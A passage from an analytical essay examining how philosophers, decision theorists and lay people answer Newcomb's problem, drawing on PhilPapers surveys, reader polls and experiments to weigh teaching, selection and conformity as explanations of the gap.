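The 2020 answers only partly fit the idea that technical training in reasoning about choice produces two-boxers. If it did, one might expect logicians and philosophers of science to answer most like decision theorists, and historians and political philosophers less so. The table below covers the comparable departments. Its shares are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

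| Specialism | Familiar respondents | Two boxes | One box | Two-boxers among those who chose a side | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 22 | 73% | 23% | 76% | 55% to 89% |
| Social and political philosophy | 62 | 48% | 19% | 71% | 56% to 83% |
| General philosophy of science | 53 | 51% | 26% | 66% | 51% to 78% |
| Philosophy of language | 100 | 47% | 25% | 65% | 54% to 75% |
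| Philosophy of mind | 96 | 45% | 25% | 64% | 52% to 75% |
| Epistemology | 129 | 47% | 32% | 60% | 50% to 69% |
| Metaphysics | 123 | 44% | 32% | 58% | 48% to 68% |
| Normative ethics | 102 | 42% | 32% | 57% | 45% to 67% |
| Philosophy of cognitive science | 50 | 36% | 32% | 53% | 37% to 69% |
| Greek and Roman philosophy | 17 | 29% | 41% | 42% | 19% to 68% |

Social and political philosophers chose two boxes about as often as decision theorists did, and much more often than metaphysicians, who spend more time on causation. Logicians, at 62%, were close to the average for all philosophers. Only specialists in Greek and Roman philosophy and in aesthetics favoured one box, and each group had only a handful of respondents. Four aestheticians chose one box and three chose two.

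The LessWrong post tentatively suggests that historians, aestheticians and applied ethicists may answer more like the public because they have had less contact with the culture of analytic philosophy, the tradition in which most work on Newcomb's problem takes place. The post acknowledges that philosophers of gender, race and sexuality don't fit this explanation, since seven of them chose two boxes and three chose one. Political philosophers don't fit it well either. The post also points out that so few people in some fields know the problem that one email discussion in a department could shift the result for the whole field.

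Most of the ranking could be noise. The post compares more than two dozen groups, many of them tiny, and some would land at the top or bottom by luck. The groups also overlap, because one person can list several specialisms. Decision theorists stand out for how much they differ from the profession as a whole, but the order of the other fields deserves little weight.

### Religion and other correlates

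*Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* reports that most theists with a view on the problem chose one box in 2009, while most atheists chose two. Among the 655 people who answered both questions, the correlation between atheism and two-boxing was 0.125. This is weak on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship. The correlation is unlikely to be due to sampling chance, but whether philosophers believe in God accounts for less than 2% of the variation in their answers.

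Two-boxers were also more likely to be physicalists, who hold that the mind is physical. The specialists surveyed in 2009 were more often atheists and physicalists than the faculty in general, and more often compatibilists, who think that free will can exist even if everything is determined. Their answers are harder to interpret because they differ from other philosophers in general outlook as well as in what they have studied, and the survey has too few specialists to separate the effects of the two.

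In the 2020 survey, one-boxers outnumbered two-boxers in some groups defined by their other views. Communitarians, who stress the claims of community in politics, favoured one box by 84 to 67, and supporters of virtue ethics, which puts character at the centre of morality, favoured it by 112 to 100. The virtue ethics result is weak support for the idea that one-boxers are judging a disposition and two-boxers a single act, because a split of 53% to 47% is barely distinguishable from an even one. The survey also had so many other answers to compare that a few such patterns would turn up by chance.

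### Yaden and Anderson's survey

In *The psychology of philosophy*, Yaden and Anderson (2021) repeated the 2009 questions with a new sample. They emailed 3,683 people, mostly at highly ranked philosophy programmes, and advertised the survey on a blog and on social media. They kept the answers of 314 people who completed it, 264 of them professors and the rest postdoctoral researchers or graduate students.

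On Newcomb's problem, 29.9% of respondents chose two boxes, 27.1% chose one and 43.0% gave some other answer. Two-boxers were 52% of those who chose a side, with an interval from 45% to 60%. The 2009 PhilPapers survey found 60%, but chance could produce a difference of about 7 points in samples of these sizes. The result is consistent with a divided profession, perhaps leaning slightly towards two boxes. The published figures are for philosophers in general, so they don't show how specialists answer.

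Yaden and Anderson also measured personality, well-being, interest in numbers and performance on a short test of whether people check their first intuitions. None of the correlations they report as reliable involved Newcomb's problem. Because they tested 70 philosophical views against each trait, they set a strict standard for reliability, and the weakest correlations to meet it were about 0.19. A correlation as weak as the one between atheism and two-boxing would probably not have met it. Their survey therefore makes a strong connection between any of these traits and philosophers' answers unlikely, but a modest one is still possible.

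PhilPapers lists the 2020 survey as its most recent survey of philosophers.

### What the question leaves out

The question about Newcomb's problem in the PhilPapers surveys has no verb, so one philosopher could answer with what people ought to do and another with what they would do. The wording of some other questions in the surveys is clearer about this. For the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one, the question was "what ought one do?" For the experience machine, a device that would give its user any experiences they liked, the 2020 question was "would you enter?"

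Specialists are used to treating the problem as a test of theories of rational choice, so they may be more likely to give a verdict. If other philosophers more often imagine themselves in front of the boxes, some of the gap between the groups could come from how people read the question. Yaden and Anderson wrote plain-language versions of all 30 questions from 2009 and gave them to philosophers who also answered the originals. Answers to the two versions were correlated for every question, which suggests that the short wording did not confuse people who knew the subject. But even when a correlation is statistically reliable, many people may answer the two versions differently.

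Respondents also had to supply the details themselves. Someone who remembers a perfect predictor is considering a different case from someone who remembers a fairly good one. The question also omits the size of the visible prize, which Nozick thought should matter.

Neither survey asked which decision theory people accept. Some of the 35 specialists who chose two boxes in 2020 may reject causal decision theory and have another reason for taking both. A follow-up question about transparent boxes would have helped separate evidential theorists from other one-boxers, since evidential theorists take both boxes when they can see what is inside.

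The options "accept" and "lean toward" give only a rough idea of respondents' confidence and don't show what they would do given their doubts. A specialist who leaned toward two boxes in the survey but weighed the theories by MacAskill's rule could still take one box with real money at stake. If ten of the 35 two-boxing specialists would do this, the survey would still show a majority of 78% for two boxes, but only 56% of those who chose a side would actually take both.

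The surveys also did not record when people reached their view. A specialist who favored taking both boxes on first hearing the problem gives the same answer as one who first favored taking one box and switched after studying the dominance argument.

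## What people without training answer

In most polls outside philosophy, a majority of people choose one box. Among readers of the *Guardian*, 53.5% did, as did 17 of 19 participants in one early experiment. But in a more recent experiment, two-thirds of the participants took both boxes. These figures are hard to compare because the groups differed in how they came to take part and in what they read about the problem.

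### The polls and experiments

Nozick reported that his friends and students split almost evenly, but he gave no count. The first count came from readers of *Scientific American* who wrote in after Gardner described the problem in his July 1973 column.

In 2016 the *Guardian* published a debate in which the philosopher Arif Ahmed argued for taking one box and the writer David Edmonds for taking two, and it polled its readers. Of the 31,854 people who voted, 53.5% favored one box (Edmonds 2025, *Thought experiment 14*). The other very large poll comes from Veritasium, a science channel on YouTube. *The obvious problem that no one can agree on*, a 2026 video (Yost and Mebius), reports more than 24,000 responses from the channel's audience, two-thirds of them for one box.

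Researchers have also run small experiments. MacCrimmon and Larsson put the problem to 19 people in 1979. In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), Shafir and Tversky discussed a version that 40 people answered. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, by Preston Greene, Andrew Latham, Kristie Miller and Michael Nielsen, reports the two most recent experiments and gives the counts for the two earlier ones.

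| Sample | Version of the problem | People who chose | One box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's friends and students, by 1969 | Nozick's own description | Not given | About half |
| *Scientific American* readers, first letters | A column with both arguments | 126 | 71% |
| *Scientific American* readers, later figure | The same column | 652 | 74% |
| MacCrimmon and Larsson, 1979 | May have suggested that the choice affects the prediction | 19 | 89% |
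| Shafir and Tversky, 1992 | A computer program predicts from a database | 40 | 65% |
| *Guardian* readers, 2016 | A debate with both arguments | 31,854 | 53.5% |
| Veritasium's audience, 2026 | A nearly perfect supercomputer, if the poll matched the video | Over 24,000 | About 67% |
| Greene and colleagues, first experiment | A game-show machine whose method is left open | 99 | 85% |
| Greene and colleagues, second experiment | The same machine, with its method described | 92 | 34% |

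### The letters to *Scientific American*

Gardner printed Nozick's analysis of the first 148 letters from readers who had tried to resolve the paradox. Eighty-nine favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking both, so 71% of those who chose a side were one-boxers. Of the rest, five proposed some form of cheating, 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, and four argued that such a predictor could not exist.

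Greene and colleagues give a larger figure, writing that 652 readers responded and that 483 of them (74%) would take one box and the rest two. That count is not in Gardner's 1974 column, where Nozick mentions only "more than 650 pages of letters". The numbers 652 and 650 are suspiciously close, but mistaking pages for people would not explain the count of 483 one-boxers.

The two figures are compatible if the larger one includes letters that arrived after the first 148. Subtracting the 126 early choices leaves 526 later ones, of which 394, or 75%, were for one box. The four-point difference from the early letters could easily be chance. The larger count must then have left out readers who refused to choose, since they wrote 15% of the early letters but none of the 652 counted. Nozick's count is safer to cite because he read the letters himself and said how he sorted them. In both counts,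 one-boxers outnumbered two-boxers by between two and three to one.

Most of the letter writers had not studied decision theory, but they were hardly typical members of the public. They had read an argument for each side and cared enough to write in. Those Nozick names include physicists, an economist and a political scientist. Many of the one-boxers had calculated the break-even accuracy of 0.5005 and saw no further difficulty.

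Other one-boxers changed the problem into an easier one. Robert Heppe of Virginia wrote that the situation was equivalent to one in which the human moves first and openly. In that case, the predictor would respond to the choice, and causal decision theory would also recommend taking one box. Nozick replied that his warning against using an easy case to settle a hard one applied here too.

Several readers said their choice would depend on when the predictor made its forecast. If it did so after they had started thinking about the problem, they would try to settle on one box, and some hoped to switch at the last minute. If it did so before they had heard of the problem, they would take both boxes, because their deliberation could no longer affect the forecast. A pollster who doesn't specify the timing will therefore get different answers from people who reason the same way.

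The two-boxers also had varied reasons. William Bamberger, an economist, gave a version of the causal theorists' reply, that one-boxers compare the average winnings of two groups of people when they should compare what one person would get from each choice. The novelist Isaac Asimov wanted both boxes as a gesture in favour of free will. He expected the second box to be empty and was willing to give up a million dollars. Nozick counted answers, so he would have counted Asimov and Bamberger together.

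### Two large polls that disagree

The *Guardian* and Veritasium figures are 13 percentage points apart. Both polls had so many respondents that chance alone would rarely move either figure by more than about 0.6 points, so either the audiences differ or something about the polls led similar people to answer differently.

Hearing the arguments may make people less inclined to take one box, but the polls give mixed evidence for this. The *Guardian* ran its poll with a debate in which Edmonds tried to persuade readers that their choice could not alter the contents. Veritasium's audience had not heard the video's arguments when they responded, because the presenters discuss the poll result in the video. But *Scientific American* readers had also seen both sides, and they favoured one box more strongly than either of the other groups.

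Answers vary with the group surveyed. The philosophy undergraduates in the 2009 PhilPapers survey split 40 to 35 in favour of one box, while readers of LessWrong have chosen it by a very large majority. People who answer polls run by newspapers or science channels are also volunteers, and a sample of 30,000 volunteers is no more representative than a sample of 300.

Respondents may also add their own assumptions to the problem. One of the Veritasium presenters, a firm two-boxer, says that taking one box would be justified if the choice could affect the past, if the game were repeated, or if the player could make a promise to the computer before it made its prediction. A respondent who assumes any of these can choose one box and still agree with causal decision theory. The video says that the supercomputer made its prediction before the player knew about the problem, but it also tells viewers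 not to worry about how the computer does this, so they can imagine that it looks into the future.

Long after the debate, Edmonds became a one-boxer following conversations with the philosopher Huw Price. He had come to think that the present might influence the past, which he says modern physics at least permits. Price told him that "everyone agrees" on taking one box if a person can affect what the predictor did. A poll would have recorded Edmonds's new answer but not the change in his view of causation that led to it.

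### Magical thinking as an explanation

The same worry applies to MacCrimmon and Larsson's 1979 experiment. According to Greene and colleagues, its participants may have thought that their choice retroactively affected the prediction. The result is also imprecise because there were only 19 participants. The 95% interval for the share of one-boxers, calculated as for the PhilPapers surveys, is 69% to 97%.

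Shafir and Tversky tried to keep participants from thinking that their choice could influence a prediction already made. In their version, a fictitious computer program made the prediction from an existing database. Twenty-six of the 40 participants (65%) still chose one box. The confidence interval runs from 50% to 78%, so the true share could be a clear majority or close to half.

Shafir and Tversky held that nobody has grounds for one-boxing once backward causation is ruled out. They attributed one-boxing to "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they believed their choice influenced the outcome, though they would deny believing it. In *Thinking through uncertainty* they connected this with a more general failure to consider each possible state of the world in turn.

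Their evidence for that failure comes partly from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which competing pays a player more than cooperating, whatever the opponent does. Many participants competed when they knew the opponent's choice, whichever it was, but cooperated when they did not know it. In Newcomb's problem, the corresponding person would take both boxes if they could see whether the opaque box was full or empty, whichever it was, but would take only the opaque box if its contents were hidden.

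Evidential decision theory recommends that pattern, so it is not necessarily a mistake. Calling it magical thinking assumes that only causal effects can justify a choice, which is where causal and evidential decision theory disagree. The experiment suggests that some people still choose one box when the story includes an ordinary explanation of the predictor's success. It cannot show whether they were confused or whether they counted the evidence as a reason.

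### Two experiments with opposite results

Greene and colleagues wanted a larger sample than earlier researchers had, and a check that people understood the story. They avoided mentioning the arguments for either choice. They replaced the boxes with a bank account, adapting Joyce's version of the problem.

In their story, a game-show host offers the participant $1,000, and a machine takes the place of Joyce's psychologist. The machine has made two million predictions and has never been wrong. The show has already deposited $1 million in the participant's account only if the machine predicted a refusal, and the participant cannot check the account before choosing. As in Joyce's version, refusing the $1,000 counts as one-boxing.

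In the first experiment, 84 of 99 participants refused the money, compared with 31 of 92 in the second. The share of one-boxers fell from 85% to 34%, a drop of 51 points (interval about 38 to 62), which is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

Greene and colleagues list the changes they had made between the two experiments:

- **The machine's method.** The second version of the story added a sentence explaining that the machine gathers information about people before they arrive and bases its prediction on that.
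- **The comprehension questions.** Participants in the first experiment answered two questions about the prizes, both about cases in which the machine was right. The second experiment had four, meant to cover every combination of choice and prediction.
- **The recruitment platform.** The first group came from Amazon Mechanical Turk and the second from Prolific. Both are websites where people do small online tasks for pay.

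A smaller change was in the wording of the possible answers to those questions. In the first experiment, the largest prize listed was "$1.01 million", which nobody could win. In the second, it was "$1million plus $1000", which is what a two-boxer wins if the machine has wrongly predicted that they would refuse the money.

### What may have caused the reversal

Greene and colleagues think the comprehension questions mattered most. They suggest that people treat a very strong correlation as a sign of a causal connection, often unconsciously. Two questions about successful predictions would reinforce this habit. A set of four questions makes people consider what happens when the machine is wrong, which shows them that the money is either in the account or not, whatever they do next.

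This fits well with Shafir and Tversky's idea that people rarely go through the possible states one by one, since the four questions make them do so. But Greene and colleagues have a weaker reason for crediting the questions more than the added sentence. They point out that Shafir and Tversky also described an ordinary method of prediction and still found that a majority one-boxed. That majority was 65%, compared with 85% in the experiment that left the method open, so describing the method may have had an effect too. The two studies were three decades apart and differed in many other ways, so comparing them can't establish whether it did.

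The change of platform could also plausibly explain the drop. Mechanical Turk and Prolific may attract people who differ in education, experience of surveys or patience for puzzles. Greene and colleagues accepted only experienced workers with high approval ratings on Mechanical Turk and describe no such requirement for Prolific. They changed the platform, the story and the questions at the same time, so it is unclear whether one change caused the whole drop or each contributed.

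The exclusions make the results still harder to interpret. Greene and colleagues removed 244 of 343 recruits from the first experiment and 228 of 320 from the second, or 71% each time. Some had failed attention checks or ignored instructions, and others had answered a comprehension question incorrectly. Participants also had to answer four questions correctly about an unrelated story, so someone who understood the game show could be excluded for a wrong answer about that story.

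Excluding people who misunderstand a story is reasonable if the aim is to learn what people think of that story, but it is a poor way to learn what the public would say. In the first experiment, one-boxers would not have been the majority among all recruits if more than 64% of the people excluded would have taken the money. In the second, one-boxers would have been the majority among all recruits if more than 57% of those excluded would have refused the money.

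The questions may also have changed the result by excluding some participants rather than by changing anyone's mind. To stay in the second experiment, participants had to give the correct prize for a case in which the machine was wrong. Someone convinced that a machine with two million successes could not fail might have answered incorrectly, and would probably have been a one-boxer. In the first experiment, the same person could pass without considering a failure. The equal exclusion rates do not rule this out, because the platforms and the other reasons for exclusion may have had opposing effects on those rates.

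The manuscript's list of four questions repeats the case of taking the money after a predicted refusal and omits the case of taking it after a correct prediction. This is probably a typing error. If participants saw the questions in that form, they were reminded twice of the $1,001,000 prize but never of the $1,000 that two-boxers nearly always receive.

A better design would recruit everyone from one platform and randomly assign them to four groups, which would differ in whether they see the sentence about the machine's method and whether they get two questions or four. Some participants should get the questions after choosing, to show whether answering them first affects the choice. At the same rate of exclusion, 100 usable answers in each group would take about 1,400 recruits. The experimenters should also publish the choices of the people they exclude, to show how much the exclusions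 affect the results.

### Whether the four questions are neutral

Greene and colleagues regard their second experiment as the better test, because it does more to rule out backward causation and draws attention to all the outcomes. They conclude that the more successfully experimenters rule out a causal link, the more likely people are to two-box.

A one-boxer could object that the four questions favour two-boxing. They cover each cell of the table behind the dominance argument equally, even though two of the cells describe a kind of error that the machine has never made. Asking only about correct predictions favours one-boxing, since it reduces the choice to a million dollars against a thousand. Schmidtz and Wright's point about drawing the table applies here, because the layout of the outcomes can favour an answer before anyone has given an argument.

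There may be no wholly neutral way to present the problem. If experimenters don't mention mistaken predictions, they leave out a fact that two-boxers consider decisive, but if they dwell on these mistakes, they play down the predictor's record, which one-boxers rely on. They could at least measure the effect of emphasis by varying it and reporting how much the answers change.

### What lay answers reveal about people's reasons

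After choosing, participants in both experiments imagined waking up with no memory of their choice and said which choice they would prefer to learn they had made. Joyce's distinction between news value and efficacy implies that a two-boxer who trusts the machine should hope they refused the money.

| Experiment and choice | Hoped to have taken the $1,000 | Hoped to have refused it |
|---|---|---|
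| First: took the money | 9 | 6 |
| First: refused it | 8 | 76 |
| Second: took the money | 56 | 5 |
| Second: refused it | 1 | 30 |

In the second experiment, 92% of two-boxers hoped to learn that they had two-boxed. Greene and colleagues infer that two-boxers without training generally do not distinguish between good news and a good choice. If so, these two-boxers reach the specialists' answer without one of the main ideas specialists use to defend it.

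The result could have other explanations. Participants answered the question about news straight after making their choice, and some may have repeated their answer to seem consistent. Others may have ignored the machine's record. Learning that one has taken the money is better news only for someone who thinks the machine is right less than 50.05% of the time, so a two-boxer who hoped for that news may have treated the machine as little better than a coin toss. Asking a separate group only about the news would help to distinguish these explanations, as would asking everyone how likely they thought the machine was to have predicted them correctly.

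One-box answers are just as hard to trace to a theory. Greene and colleagues discuss an argument by the philosopher Dilip Ninan that people drawn to one box need not have evidential intuitions. Ninan points to medical cases, similar to Nozick's story of the son who gives up scholarship for baseball, in which people no longer feel drawn to the act that brings good news. He also argues that anyone faced with Newcomb's problem should give some small probability to their choice affecting what is in the boxes. With the usual payoffs, that would be enough for causal decision theory to recommend taking one box.

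If lay one-boxers tacitly assume that their choice affects the prediction, they are choosing as a causal theorist would in the situation they have in mind, and any mistake they make is about the facts of the story rather than about how to choose. This is only a plausible interpretation of the two results, because Greene and colleagues did not ask participants whether they believed their choice had such an influence.

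The experimenters also tested another explanation for two-boxing. Two-boxers stress that the contents of the boxes are already settled, so they might be people who care less about the past in general. Many people prefer pleasures to lie in the future and pains in the past, a tendency called future bias. The experimenters tested for it with a story about a pill that causes pain or pleasure, in which the participant cannot remember whether they have already taken it. Future bias was about as common in both groups, appearing in 36% of one-boxers and 40% of two-boxers in the first experiment, and in 42% and 38% in the second. The samples are too small to exclude a modest link, but a general indifference to the past does not seem to explain why people take both boxes.

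### How much of the gap could come from presentation

In most of the polls, a majority of lay people one-box, but this is not a stable fact about how people without training reason. The size of the majority varies too much, and the majority reversed in the second experiment after fairly small changes. Even if the recruitment platform caused the whole reversal, the generalisation would be doubtful, because it would hold for one ordinary group of online workers and fail for another.

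The gap with specialists therefore varies too. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 78% of specialists who chose a side were two-boxers. That share is 63 points higher than among the first experiment's participants, 45 points higher than among Veritasium's audience and about 31 points higher than among the *Guardian*'s readers. It is only 12 points higher than among the second experiment's participants, and with samples of this size the true difference could be zero. The second experiment's participants were also more likely to two-box than philosophers in general, 56% of whom did so.

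The shift between the two experiments is larger than the gap between specialists and either of the big audiences. If presentation caused most of that shift, it could in principle account for the whole gap. But the 2020 PhilPapers figures are evidence against that, because specialists and other philosophers saw the same one-line question and the share of two-boxers was still 24 points higher among specialists.

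The *Guardian*'s readers and the specialists differ by 31 points, and 24 of those points also separate the specialists from other philosophers who answered an identical question. That leaves about seven points for all the differences between newspaper readers and non-specialist philosophers, including the wording of the question. The same subtraction leaves about 21 points for Veritasium's audience. These are rough limits, and they would be too low if specialists and other philosophers understood the short question differently.

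The effects of presentation and teaching may also overlap. Specialists know all four outcomes by heart, so whichever version of the problem they read, they already have in mind the table that the second experiment made its participants work through. If answering four questions about prizes can turn a one-boxer into a two-boxer, a course in decision theory may work partly by teaching students to lay out the problem that way every time. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning the two versions of the game-show story within a group of specialists and a group of lay people. If the explanation is right, the version should have a large effect on lay people's answers and almost none on specialists'.

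## Teaching, selection and conformity

A course that teaches students to lay out all four outcomes could turn one-boxers into two-boxers, but the two-boxing majority among decision theorists could have other causes. Students might find the dominance argument convincing, or adopt their teachers' answer without thinking much about it. Hardly anyone may change their mind, and people who already favour two boxes may be more likely to become decision theorists.

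### Five explanations

A student might take one box when she first hears the problem and both boxes as a specialist ten years later. She may have studied the dominance argument and accepted it. She may have misread the problem at first, perhaps thinking the predictor could see the future, and changed her answer once she understood it. Or she may have conformed, taking both boxes because her teachers did.

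Selection could also have produced the two-boxing majority without anyone changing their mind. Two-boxers may be more likely to take up decision theory, perhaps because they agree with most of what they read. Or one-boxers may take it up just as often but leave sooner, because they find the literature wrong-headed or get less encouragement.

| Explanation | Who changes their mind | When two-boxing becomes more common | What happens in an unfamiliar case with the same structure |
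|---|---|---|---|
| Learning an argument | Students it convinces | After they study the argument | They apply the argument there too |
| Understanding the story | Students who had misread it | Once the story is clear, even if they hear no argument | Their answer changes only if they had misread that case as well |
| Entry into the field | Nobody | Before the first class | Nobody's answer changes |
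| Dropping out | Nobody | As one-boxers leave | Nobody's answer changes |
| Conformity | Students who learn what their teachers think | After the teachers' view becomes known | They have no answer to copy |

The best evidence that understanding the story matters comes from the two game-show experiments. The version with the fuller story produced far fewer one-boxers, although other changes between the experiments may explain the drop. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* concedes that even with the fuller story, a participant could have taken the machine's information to include facts from the future, though its authors doubt that many did. A specialist would be very unlikely to make this mistake.

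Researchers cannot separate these explanations with a survey that asks each person once. The 19 specialists who chose two boxes in 2009 could all have favoured two boxes from the start or all have converted, and the count would be the same. Comparing them with the undergraduates of 2009 doesn't settle the question either, because most of the specialists would have met Newcomb's problem years earlier, through different teachers and books. The undergraduates who chose a side already knew the problem, so teaching may have influenced their answers too.

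Livengood, Sytsma and colleagues (2010) faced the same difficulty when studying reflectiveness in *Philosophical Temperament*. They compared more than 4,000 philosophers and non-philosophers and found that the philosophers were more reflective, even after controlling for overall education. They could not tell whether training had made the philosophers more reflective or whether reflective people tend to go into philosophy, and they suggested following the same people over time.

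### How strong each explanation would have to be

The 2009 counts show the size of the difference that each explanation would have to account for. Among undergraduates who chose a side, 40 took one box and 35 took two, or 0.875 two-boxers for every one-boxer. Among specialists, 8 took one box and 19 took two, or 2.375 two-boxers per one-boxer.

If nobody ever changed their mind, two-boxers would have to become and remain specialists at about 2.7 times the rate of one-boxers (2.375 / 0.875).

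If one-boxers and two-boxers are equally likely to become specialists, and people only switch from one box to two, about 44% of one-boxers would have to switch for their share to fall from 40 in 75 (53.3%) to 8 in 27 (29.6%). If 10% of two-boxers switched the other way, about 53% of one-boxers would have to switch.

The two processes could also work together:

| Two-boxers' rate of entry, compared with one-boxers' | One-boxers who would also have to switch |
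|---|---|
| The same | 44% |
| 1.5 times as high | 31% |
| 2 times as high | 19% |
| 2.7 times as high | None |

A factor of 2.7 would be large for a single decision, but becoming a specialist involves several. If two-boxers were 1.4 times as likely as one-boxers to go to graduate school, 1.4 times as likely to then choose decision theory and 1.4 times as likely to stay in the profession, the combined factor would be about 2.7. Conversion could build up in the same way. If 18% of the remaining one-boxers switched to two-boxing at each of three stages, about 45% would have switched by the end.

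The estimates are also very imprecise because they depend on so few specialists. The 95% interval for the factor of 2.7 runs from about 1.1 to 7, so the true difference could require hardly any selection or a great deal. Comparing the same undergraduates with the larger group of specialists from 2020 (about 35 two-boxers and 10 one-boxers) raises the required factor to 4, or the share of one-boxers who would have to switch to 58%. This comparison is only a rough guide because the two surveys used different methods.

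None of these figures is extreme enough to rule out either process. They also don't show why people switched, since an argument, a clearer understanding of the scenario or a wish to agree with one's teachers could each have led 44% of one-boxers to change their answer.

### A study that followed the same students

In a University of Warsaw project published in 2023, Bartosz Maćkiewicz, Katarzyna Kuś and Witold Hensel followed students through a philosophy degree, though not to study Newcomb's problem. *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One's Intuitions?*, an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, summarises the project.

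The researchers gave students the same ten thought experiments at the start of each of six semesters, and once more after the degree should have ended. In all, 226 students took part, some studying philosophy and the rest, a comparison group, studying cognitive science. Students answered a question about each case and rated their confidence. The researchers combined the two into a score from −5 to 5, where the sign showed the answer and the size showed the confidence.

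The ten cases came from the study of knowledge, language, action, ethics and personal identity, and did not include Newcomb's problem. The results therefore apply to it only by analogy, but this kind of study can separate the effects of teaching from those of selection.

The clearest changes involved two cases about knowledge. In Gettier cases, someone's justified belief is true by luck, and most philosophers deny that this is knowledge. In the fake-barn case, a driver passing through an area full of barn façades happens to look at the only real barn. The epistemology course covered both thoroughly in the first semester. Between the first and second tests, the philosophy students' average score on the Gettier case moved 1.6 points towards denying knowledge, while the cognitive science students' average stayed roughly the same. On the fake-barn case, the philosophy students went from attributing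 knowledge to withholding it, and they still leaned towards withholding it at the end of the study.

The philosophy students' answers changed much less on a third case about knowledge than on the other two, with no clear move towards the standard view. In this case, a man called Truetemp has a device in his head that gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature without his knowing why. As far as the researchers knew, undergraduate classes did not cover it. The researchers also found no change over time on Nozick's experience machine, which they believed the classes left out too.

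Some effects of teaching faded. In Judith Thomson's violinist case, a person wakes up connected to a sick violinist who will die if disconnected. Thomson argued that the person has no duty to stay connected. During the ethics course, philosophy students moved about a point towards thinking the person does have this duty, but they had moved back by the next test. The researchers think the course probably caused the initial shift, even though it went against the standard view.

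### Entry, drop-out and what the researchers concluded

The researchers also tested for both forms of selection. At the start of their degrees, philosophy and cognitive science students gave similar answers on most of the ten cases but differed considerably on two, the fake barns and a case about whether someone brings about a side effect intentionally. So people who choose philosophy may already have some unusual intuitions.

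To study drop-out, the researchers compared the first-test answers of students who were still responding at the third test with those of students who were not, and found no statistically significant differences. They also repeated the main analysis using only students who had completed at least six of the seven tests. The large shifts on the Gettier and fake-barn cases remained, so the departure of students with unorthodox answers cannot explain them.

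Philosophers often defend using thought experiments by claiming that training makes them better judges of such cases. If training gave students a general skill, their answers should have changed across all areas of philosophy. If it gave them a skill specific to one area, studying knowledge should have changed their answers to all the knowledge cases. Neither happened. The researchers allow that students might acquire a separate skill for each case, but they doubt that this counts as a skill. They think it more likely that students adopted the answers they had learned in class, often without much deliberation, though they say this doesn't explain everything they observed.

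If Newcomb's problem works in the same way as Gettier cases, specialists may favour two boxes partly because their courses presented two-boxing as the standard answer. The analogy is imperfect because philosophers largely agree about Gettier cases, so students everywhere learn much the same answer. Philosophers are almost evenly split on Newcomb's problem, and the answer students learn could depend on who teaches them.

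### Objections to the Warsaw conclusion

Several readers of Daily Nous objected that undergraduates are not professional philosophers. Maćkiewicz replied that some defenders of philosophical expertise, including Timothy Williamson, think it begins to develop during undergraduate study. He also agreed that the results should be generalised with caution. The objection seems stronger for Newcomb's problem than for most cases, because an undergraduate may spend a few hours on it, while a specialist may have spent years on the arguments and written some of them.

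Another reader thought the study measured the wrong thing, since philosophers' expertise should lie mainly in constructing arguments rather than in giving yes-or-no answers. This seems right about philosophy in general. But the gap over Newcomb's problem is a difference in answers, so studying it requires looking at how answers change.

The comparison group, cognitive science students, also took about 150 hours of compulsory philosophy, and both groups took the same 120-hour logic course. Any effect those classes had on both groups would not show up as a difference between them. But the cognitive science students' answers to the two taught cases about knowledge stayed fairly stable, so a general effect of logic on those cases seems unlikely.

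A more serious problem is that understanding one case, like merely conforming on it, may not change students' answers to others. Someone who sees why lucky true beliefs are not knowledge has learned something about luck, but that doesn't obviously tell them what to say about Truetemp, whose beliefs are reliable. The lack of change on Truetemp is therefore weak evidence that students merely copied the Gettier answer. The epistemology lecturers all said they had worked hard to make sure students understood the two cases they taught, which fits either interpretation.

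The violinist result doesn't fit simple conformity well either. If students were copying the standard answer, they should have moved towards it, but they moved away. The researchers suspect that ethics teachers were more likely to encourage students to challenge the standard view. Perhaps some students adopted the challenge instead, but then the "taught answer" is hard to identify in advance.

The drop-out result gives some reason to doubt that unorthodox undergraduates leave in large numbers, although students could also stop answering the questionnaire without leaving the degree. It is weak evidence about who becomes a decision theorist, because the study ended before students chose a specialism or an academic career, when most of the selection into decision theory would take place.

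### Selection and improvement in reasoning

Far larger samples are available on the related question of whether studying philosophy makes people reason better. *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?*, a review by Michael Prinzing and Michael Vazquez, found that philosophers were better at logical reasoning and more open-minded than other people, but found no good evidence that philosophy had made them so. In one sample, students in the first week of an introductory course already scored far above the population average on a test of reflection.

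Prinzing and Vazquez then compared students at the start and end of college in *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers* (2025), using records of 649,511 students at 804 American colleges and universities, including 4,843 philosophy majors. A verbal score one standard deviation higher on the SAT, an admissions test, went with 57% greater odds of majoring in philosophy. Students who described themselves as more curious and intellectually rigorous were also more likely to choose it, but mathematical scores made no detectable difference.

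Philosophy majors still scored higher on two tests at the end of college after the researchers adjusted for these earlier scores. On the verbal section of the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants, their adjusted average was 573 out of 800, compared with 540 for other students. On the LSAT, the law school admission test, their adjusted average was 157, compared with 155. Philosophy ranked first among 57 majors on both. It ranked 30th on the quantitative section of the GRE, where philosophy majors did not differ significantly from other students.

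Prinzing and Vazquez point out that the SAT has no logic section, so adjusting for SAT scores may not remove every earlier difference in logical ability. They also checked whether only the strongest philosophy students took the later tests, and found no sign that ability affected who took them more among philosophy students than among others. There is good evidence that selection and training both contribute to philosophers' performance, but weaker evidence of how much each contributes.

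The study did not include Newcomb's problem, and better reasoning need not lead to two-boxing, since capable reasoners defend both answers. But it helps assess one version of the selection explanation, that two-boxers might become philosophers because they have stronger verbal ability. If each standard deviation of verbal ability multiplies the odds of entering the specialism by 1.57, as it does the odds of choosing the major, a factor of 2.7 would require two-boxers to score about 2.2 standard deviations higher than one-boxers. A difference of that size would be hard to miss, and Yaden and Anderson reported no reliable link between philosophers' answers to Newcomb's problem and their reflection scores. If selection accounts for much of the gap, it probably works through a trait more closely related to the problem, such as a liking for causal arguments.

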